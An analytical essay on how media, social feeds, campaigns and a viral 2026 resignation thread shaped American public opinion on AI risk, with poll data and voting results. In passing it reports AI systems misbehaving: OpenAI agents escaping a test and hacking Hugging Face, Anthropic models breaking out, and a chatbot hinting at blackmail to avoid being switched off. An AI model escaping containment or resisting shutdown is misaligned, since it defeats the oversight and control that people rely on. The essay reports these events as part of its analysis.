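The Center for AI Safety's statement got much of its attention because of who signed it, so it matters whether a warning persuades more people when it comes from a scientist, a company head or a politician. To test this properly, researchers would give the same warning to randomly assigned groups and change only the name attached to it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers looser evidence on whether warnings from company heads persuade people. The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listen. In July, participants heard a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies developing AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks.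 Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In its August script, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect", and dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

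This doesn't show that an incident persuades people better than an executive does, because Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. The firm also doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. Still, the reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out frightening messages about AI. These participants seem to have wanted a reason to believe the danger was real.

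Distrust is one plausible reason executives made poor messengers. Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a warning from someone who is still building the technology can make people suspect their motives. Distrust wouldn't explain why liberals were more receptive than conservatives, though, and we can't tell from the focus groups whether conservatives would have listened to a scientist or to a politician from their own party. YouGov's split-sample test on a pause suggests that citing experts in general may not add much either.

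The focus groups also suggest that campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe to gain support for rules. In July, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about future disasters. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation". But the opposing script, which promised huge gains in health and wealth, contained what Engagious itself calls "weak arguments", so the groups did not test support for the proposals against the strongest opposing case.

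## How news and social media put AI risk on the public agenda

One reading session can change people's answers to a survey, but months of news may matter more by making an issue seem important. McCombs and Shaw measured that effect in a study published in 1972. In the autumn of 1968 they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet chosen a presidential candidate, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over much the same weeks, they counted how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. Across five main issues, the voters' priorities matched the news coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.96.

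Five issues in one town is a small test, and a correlation can't show whether coverage or concern came first. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about, or an event such as a riot may raise both. Later studies covered longer periods. McCombs describes one that interviewed people in nine waves during 1976 and also found strong effects. Over the 1960s, the correlation between news magazines' coverage and the problems Americans told Gallup were most important was 0.78. Most such comparisons give 0.5 or more, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in how important people think issues are. Prices, wars and personal experience may explain much of the rest.

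For AI, the theory predicts that heavy coverage will lead more people to name it as an important problem, whichever side they take.

### How much coverage AI risk has received

News about AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

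The researchers also used software to identify language about warnings, risks, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Nearly all of the increase in number came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, so a regular reader would have seen far more warnings even if journalists had not become any gloomier.

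They did become somewhat gloomier, though. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to about 30%.

ChatGPT was not the only cause of the growth. In March 2023, during the second six months, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and this study can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's. The study period ends a day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, too soon to capture the response. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages, so the true growth could be smaller.

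Most of the additional coverage was probably about more immediate dangers than extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no argument about risk.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined a larger collection of English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 42,853 articles about AI, 16,312 reported some harm. About half of those (50.6%) covered what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risk, or under 3% of all the AI articles. Right-leaning outlets raised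 it slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% to 6.8%). These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the harms, and when the researchers checked its work, they found about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

A few outlets can account for a large share of a country's articles in a news study. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covered 12,385 articles on AI's negative impacts. *The Guardian* published 38% of the British ones, and *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC together published about 30% of the American ones. People who get their news from local television would have seen a different mix of stories.

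Over a third of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI in late 2024, although it made up a small part of the coverage. The coverage better matched how important people considered the issue, which is what agenda setting is about. Few of the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI among their top issues.

### How feeds choose what people see

Many people now get news from social media feeds that platforms rank by predicted engagement. The platform gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from others. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the chances that the user will like it, share it or reply to it. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight for that action, adds up the results to score the post, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It then uses the user's reactions as data for later rankings.

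Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A calm post about AI has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. An alarming post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The platform ranks the alarming post first, even though fewer people like it, because it draws more replies, perhaps many of them from people who want to argue with it.

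Creators learn which titles attract viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about a chatbot that, in one of Anthropic's tests, hinted at using blackmail to stop people from switching it off. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

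*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking changes opinions by randomly assigning active American users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological one. The experiment lasted seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11%, compared with 27% in the chronological feed) and a larger share from political activists (27%, compared with 22%).

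About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no clear effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts the ranked feed introduced them to, though they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users.

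Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested one kind of content instead of a whole ranking system. Their article appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension. For a week, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds, or left the feed alone. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically significant. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no clear difference in emotions after the experiment.

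Political posts got more engagement than other posts in that study, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. So the most frightening post about AI won't necessarily get the most engagement.

Neither experiment asked about AI. The most relevant result is the shift in policy priorities, since a priority is close to what researchers mean by salience. Opinion on AI may be easier to shift than opinion on the issues in the experiment, because many people have held a view on AI for only a year or two and the parties disagree less about it. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, but that doesn't show whether it would favour warnings about AI or dismissals of them. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI company and can change the ranking at any time. The finding that people keep following new accounts probably applies best to AI, since it depends on an ordinary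 habit. Someone who followed several AI researchers during a week of alarming news would still see their posts months later.

### From one post to a national story

A story usually needs several kinds of amplification to reach most of the public. People share a post with their followers, and the platform's ranking system shows it to strangers if it draws early reactions. Journalists who watch social media for leads then report on the reaction. Once the story is on television, reporters ask politicians about it, and each answer gives reporters more to cover and users another clip to share. The September 2026 resignation thread took this route from X to a White House response within a week, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026).

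A preference cascade may explain why one post sets this off when a hundred similar ones disappear. In a preference cascade, people who already hold a view start to voice it once they see enough others doing so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of such behaviour in 1978. Imagine 100 people who are privately worried about AI. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must have spoken before that person will.

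Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Now two have spoken, so the person with threshold 2 joins in, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and their threshold rises to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. If that threshold returns to 1, all 100 people speak.

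| Thresholds in the group | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 1 |
| 0, 1, … 39, 41, 41, 42, … 99 | 40 |

In general, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. The chain stops at the smallest x for which F(x) = x, because everyone who would speak after x people have spoken has already done so. In the first group, F(x) = x + 1 for every x below 100, so one more person is always ready to speak until 100 people have spoken.

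The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. No survey could detect that difference, yet one group is in uproar and the other is almost silent. If real cascades work like this, polls can show that many people are worried, but not whether they are about to say so.

Amplification can restart a stalled chain. Suppose news coverage makes each speaker in the second group look like two. The single speaker now looks like two, so both people with a threshold of 2 speak. Those three look like six, and the chain continues until everyone in the group speaks.

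In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI, describes something similar less formally, comparing earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026 the ground had dried out, after events such as the summer's hacking incident and OpenAI's solution of a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. In the model, this would mean that people's thresholds had fallen.

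The model is hard to test, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance and almost any sudden change fits it afterwards. A cascade could have released a lot of existing concern, since 80% of Americans had told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI. But many of them may have kept quiet because the subject didn't come up, rather than because they were waiting for others to speak up. A warning from an insider can also change what people believe, which is persuasion rather than a cascade. Surveys on how often people talk about AI, and how many others they think share their worries, would help tell the two apart.

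### What a view count measures

Campaigners and journalists often use view counts as evidence that a message reached the public. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it. Someone who sees the post on both a phone and a computer is counted twice.

One post from the resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had 24.1 million views, 119,000 likes and 13,800 reposts, or about one like per 200 views and one repost per 1,750. If the average person saw the post three times, it reached about 8 million people. Even if they were all American adults, that would be only 3% of the US adult population.

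The count can also understate the post's influence, because it leaves out everyone who heard about the post from television, a newspaper or a friend. Nor does it measure agreement. People share posts to mock as well as to endorse them, and someone who opened Spartz's video because of the word "murder" may not have been convinced by it.

### Paid campaigns

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI rules pay to spread their messages. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an industry-backed group that planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections).

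Election contributions are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and similar groups, including money from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of it pays for arguments about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

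Executives have also paid for advertisements to improve the reputation of data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads About How AI Data Centers Are Actually Good*. They had reason to, because opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer, according to Annenberg.

Some of the industry's promotion seems to be hidden. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry, and most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, though one named Build American AI. The links in the posts passed through a tracking address that Model Republic ties to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. This makes payment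 likely but doesn't prove it for each post. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, but it published its data for others to check.

The Future of Life Institute launched a campaign called "Protect What's Human" in February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements, according to *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (Cardinal & Pine, 2026). That is about 14 cents per adult in the state. The institute has also funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a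 month on them.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, pays established creators to make videos. It counts 14 such videos in 2025, by creators with more than 20 million subscribers in total. One paid video got 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 together got just over 8,000. Paying creators got ControlAI a much larger audience, but view counts don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said after working with ControlAI that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

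ControlAI says on its website that it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Messages are a better sign of commitment than video views, but one supporter can write to several officials, and some senders may have been convinced before they saw any video. More than 110 British lawmakers have also backed ControlAI's campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares that recruitment with eight other British campaigns and recommends further funding, but the comparison concerns lawmakers, not the public. ControlAI now wants far more money, under a plan titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

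None of these figures comes from a test with a comparison group. The Future of Life Institute could have run such a test fairly easily by choosing at random which states or towns got its advertisements, and polling both there and in other places before and after the advertisements ran.

Some people in the industry nonetheless credit the campaigners with a large effect. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. The timing makes that doubtful. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the institute's advertisements began less than six weeks before the second poll. The five states contain about 9% of the US population, so even if everyone there had switched to "more harm", the national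 figure would have risen by only about 5 points. Online videos are harder to rule out because they reach the whole country, but ControlAI's two sponsored hits had 3.4 million views between them, while an 11-point rise represents nearly 30 million adults.

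## The September 2026 resignation thread and what it changed

Six weeks before one researcher's resignation made AI risk a national story in the United States, employees of companies building the most advanced AI published an open letter warning about the pace of their work. It had 1,134 signatories when it was published on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) found 1,324 names on it by 2 August. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's other founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

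According to the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Governments and companies might then need to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

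The signatories wanted someone to develop a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore overstated their request by reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI development. The modest request probably helped the letter attract company heads as well as people like Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose personal comment described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

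The letter does not mention the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, although news of the attack broke at about the same time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI disclosed them at the end of July, and in August outside investigators found they were worse than its first announcements had implied. Anthropic announced break-outs by its own models within about a week of OpenAI, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

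### Seven posts and the replies

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

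The blogger paddo (2026) quotes several of Coxon's later posts in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon wrote that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but was racing to be first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought stopping this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI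 doomer moment break the internet*).

These replies are good evidence for one of Coxon's main factual claims, about what some senior people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is right. Fortune (2026) compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical answer was a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, so even experts' answers seem to depend heavily on wording.

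Coxon began a media tour on the day he posted, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, about Hubinger's estimate. According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god".

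Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been working on it before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg argues that no earlier resignation or open letter had drawn such a fast response from both American parties.

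### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

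The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult.
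3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability. The essay argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. It also argues for slowing down to allow public deliberation, since society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

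The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call, according to a report that day, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

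Coxon's thread may have influenced when the essay appeared, and how quickly competitors agreed with it, more than what it proposed. Although Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", both of the essay's reasons date from the summer, and he had signed a letter about pacing in July.

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Coxon was willing to consider a temporary ban, while Amodei wanted companies to keep improving their models at a slower rate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to gain from rules that suited the leader. This objection applies mainly to voluntary commitments, since Amodei also asked governments to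 make other companies admit evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and his announcement drew about 1 million views in two days.

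The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure counts views, not people. Most people who saw the first post probably didn't read far into the thread. Another post in it, which Zeteo reproduced, had about a seventh of the views the first eventually got. The idea of a temporary ban, which came near the end, may have reached far fewer people than the line about gambling with our lives.

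Sharma's post had about one repost for every 200 views, while Coxon's had one for every 1,030, about a fifth of Sharma's rate. This would make sense if X's ranking system and the news coverage brought Coxon's post to many people who don't normally follow arguments about AI safety.

Lichtenberg explains the difference in reach by saying that the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can voice without seeming extreme, had widened to include talk of an AI catastrophe. That mostly redescribes what happened, because it leaves out why the window widened.

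Forlini's explanation is that the Hugging Face attack gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue when many were already worried about data centres and jobs. The timing fits, since Sharma's warning came five months before the attack and Coxon's came less than two months after it. But most people in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the attack. Those groups were too small to represent the country, and journalists and regular X users are more likely to have known about it. The attack may have done more to make them spread Coxon's warning than to make everyone else readier to believe it.

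Another theory is that the thread drew attention because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. paddo argues that a resignation is one person's claim, but becomes a disclosure when a senior colleague confirms it and attaches a number. Yet far more insiders, including Amodei, supported the July letter, and it drew much less attention. The letter's language was also much duller. It warned about "capability development", while Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all". Plain words from an insider and quick confirmation by other insiders together seem to explain the response better than either does alone.

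One runaway success and a handful of earlier warnings are too few cases to test these explanations properly. Also, if the huge response was a preference cascade, it could have had a smaller cause.

### Did the attention change opinion?

Garfinkle (2026) wrote on 14 September, in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, that people were now "far more afraid". To check this, we need poll questions asked in the same words before and after 8 September.

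Many of the polls in the news that month can't measure the thread's effect on public opinion. Data for Progress did most or all of its interviews before the thread. Public First's poll for *Politico* came after it, but no earlier survey with the same question is available for comparison.

The table shows the closest available comparisons. In the first two rows, the same pollster repeated a question. The third row compares similar questions from two pollsters, YouGov and AP-NORC, so it is only a rough check.

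| Opinion | Before the thread | After the thread | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19–23 March | 53%, published 30 September | −2 points |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters and Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, four days to 20 September | +3 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 65%, ending 1 June | 64%, 24–28 September | −1 point |

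Each of these changes could be due to chance. Given sampling error, the Reuters result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the thread could have turned several million more Americans against AI without this poll confirming it. Quinnipiac's result makes a rise of more than about 3 points unlikely, if its September poll had about the same margin of error as its March one.

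The thread may still have had an effect. The three questions were about AI's pace or its effects on daily life and society, while Coxon wrote about extinction. Someone could have become terrified of superintelligence and still think chatbots are useful at work. YouGov reported in September that concern about AI was rising quickly, so a question closer to what Coxon wrote might have shown a shift. Research on agenda setting suggests that heavy coverage mainly changes how important people think an issue is, which none of the three questions measured.

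Even a clear rise would not have shown that the thread caused it. Quinnipiac's March poll and YouGov's June poll both took place before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so any change since then combines the effects of the attack and the thread. The August Reuters poll comes closer to separating them because it followed the first disclosure at the end of July. But if many people first heard about the attack from coverage of Coxon, as the focus groups suggest is possible, the thread had some of its effect by spreading news of the attack, and the two effects can't be fully separated even in principle. Amodei's essay and the endorsements from other company heads also came before the later polls.

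A pollster could have learned more by interviewing a few hundred people every day from late July to October. A jump on 9 September, before Amodei published anything, would have suggested that the thread was the cause. Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would not have been enough, because people who follow AI news probably had different opinions to begin with.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

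Some critics thought the thread offered too little evidence. Forlini objected that Coxon published no emails or screenshots, gave no specific example of executives ignoring a danger, and proposed no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The thread does not show that either company was negligent in any particular case, so the complaint about evidence is fair. The complaint about legislation is less fair because Coxon did raise the possibility of a temporary ban, although he didn't give enough detail to write one into law.

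Others questioned how much he could know. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Accounts of his time at Anthropic range from about six weeks to a few months. Fortune's headline added to the confusion by referring to three years "at the lab", though he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His short stay is a good reason to be careful with his account of how Anthropic's leaders think. It matters less to his claim about what AI researchers believe, because people who had been there longer confirmed it.

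A more general criticism is that such warnings help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares at enormous valuations. To justify those valuations, they need to be selling extraordinarily powerful technology, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. It also suggests that AI can handle everyday office work such as email. Serazio thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to, and accepts that the risks may be real.

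Coxon had anticipated this, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. This makes it hard to believe that he was trying to profit from Anthropic's share price, but it doesn't answer Serazio, whose argument is about the effect on the companies, not Coxon's motives. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is more relevant. He told *Fortune* that the decision was due to safety concerns, as Garfinkle reports. A company that expected fear to raise its share price would have had a reason to go ahead, although it might also have had other reasons to wait.

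It is unclear whether the warnings work as marketing. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of catastrophe, but they didn't ask whether anyone wanted to buy it. Most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies, which suggests that the warnings, if they are a sales pitch, haven't won over the public. They could still persuade investors, who only need to believe that the technology is powerful. A warning can be both profitable and true, so evidence about who benefits from it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

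Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also notes that the warnings came just before the companies planned to sell shares, but makes a separate argument about the risk itself. Benthall uses a standard formula in which risk is the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and argues that more ordinary harms from AI are far more likely than extinction. But the formula doesn't justify ignoring extinction, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million deaths on average, more than many likelier harms would cause. Benthall's objection that "AI" is too vague a term for the hazard is better, since nobody can estimate the probability of something they haven't defined.

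Ball goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. People assume that those who build a technology know best what it will do, and journalists rarely challenge them. This is a reasonable warning about Hubinger's 10%, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. It is less persuasive as history, because Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

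*I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) argues that companies use predictions of doom to build hype and influence regulation while people suffer from pollution, faked sexual images and disinformation. The experiments on extinction headlines found little sign that such headlines make readers less worried about present harms. But survey experiments can't test Tenbarge's claim about regulation, which concerns what companies gain from lawmakers. A better test would compare what the companies say in public about extinction with the rules on pollution and faked images that their lobbyists support or oppose.

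## Whether concern about AI changes votes and laws

Very few American voters name AI as their top concern, though many say it matters when a pollster brings it up. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked 1,793 adults which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, without giving them a list (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey Final Topline*, 2026). Only 2% named technology or AI, compared with 27% who named the economy or the cost of living.

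Another 1,761 adults got the same question with five issues to choose from. Health care rose from 4% to 19%, presumably because people saw it on the list. AI wasn't on the list, but including it would probably have raised its share too, so polls that mention AI by name overstate how much people care about it unprompted.

The figures below from other pollsters come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and from Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*.

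| Question | AI or data centres | Another issue in the same poll | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one issue candidates should talk about | 2% (technology or AI) | Economy, 27% | Pew, July |
| The most important issue in your vote | 3% (data centres) | Ranked 14th of 15 issues | TrueDot, October |
| Extremely important to your vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% | Gallup, October |
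| Among the most important issues in your vote | 35% (AI) | Economy, 85% | AP-NORC, October |
| A crucial or major factor in your vote | 56% (AI and data centres) | Government corruption, 90% | NBC exit poll, November |

Question format makes a similar difference for other issues. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a May poll of 1,500 likely voters, 1% chose AI as the top priority for Congress and 2% chose the conflict with Iran. But in an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said the Iran war was among the most important issues in their vote.

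TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably prefers the lower figure, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, since some people who were influenced slightly will answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

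None of these pollsters asked the same question before and after the resignation thread of September 2026. The 2% in July and the 3% in late October suggest that AI did not become a leading issue, but the October question was only about data centres, so it could have missed people newly worried about superintelligence.

### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. It received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, according to Lundry, who tracked all the results. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

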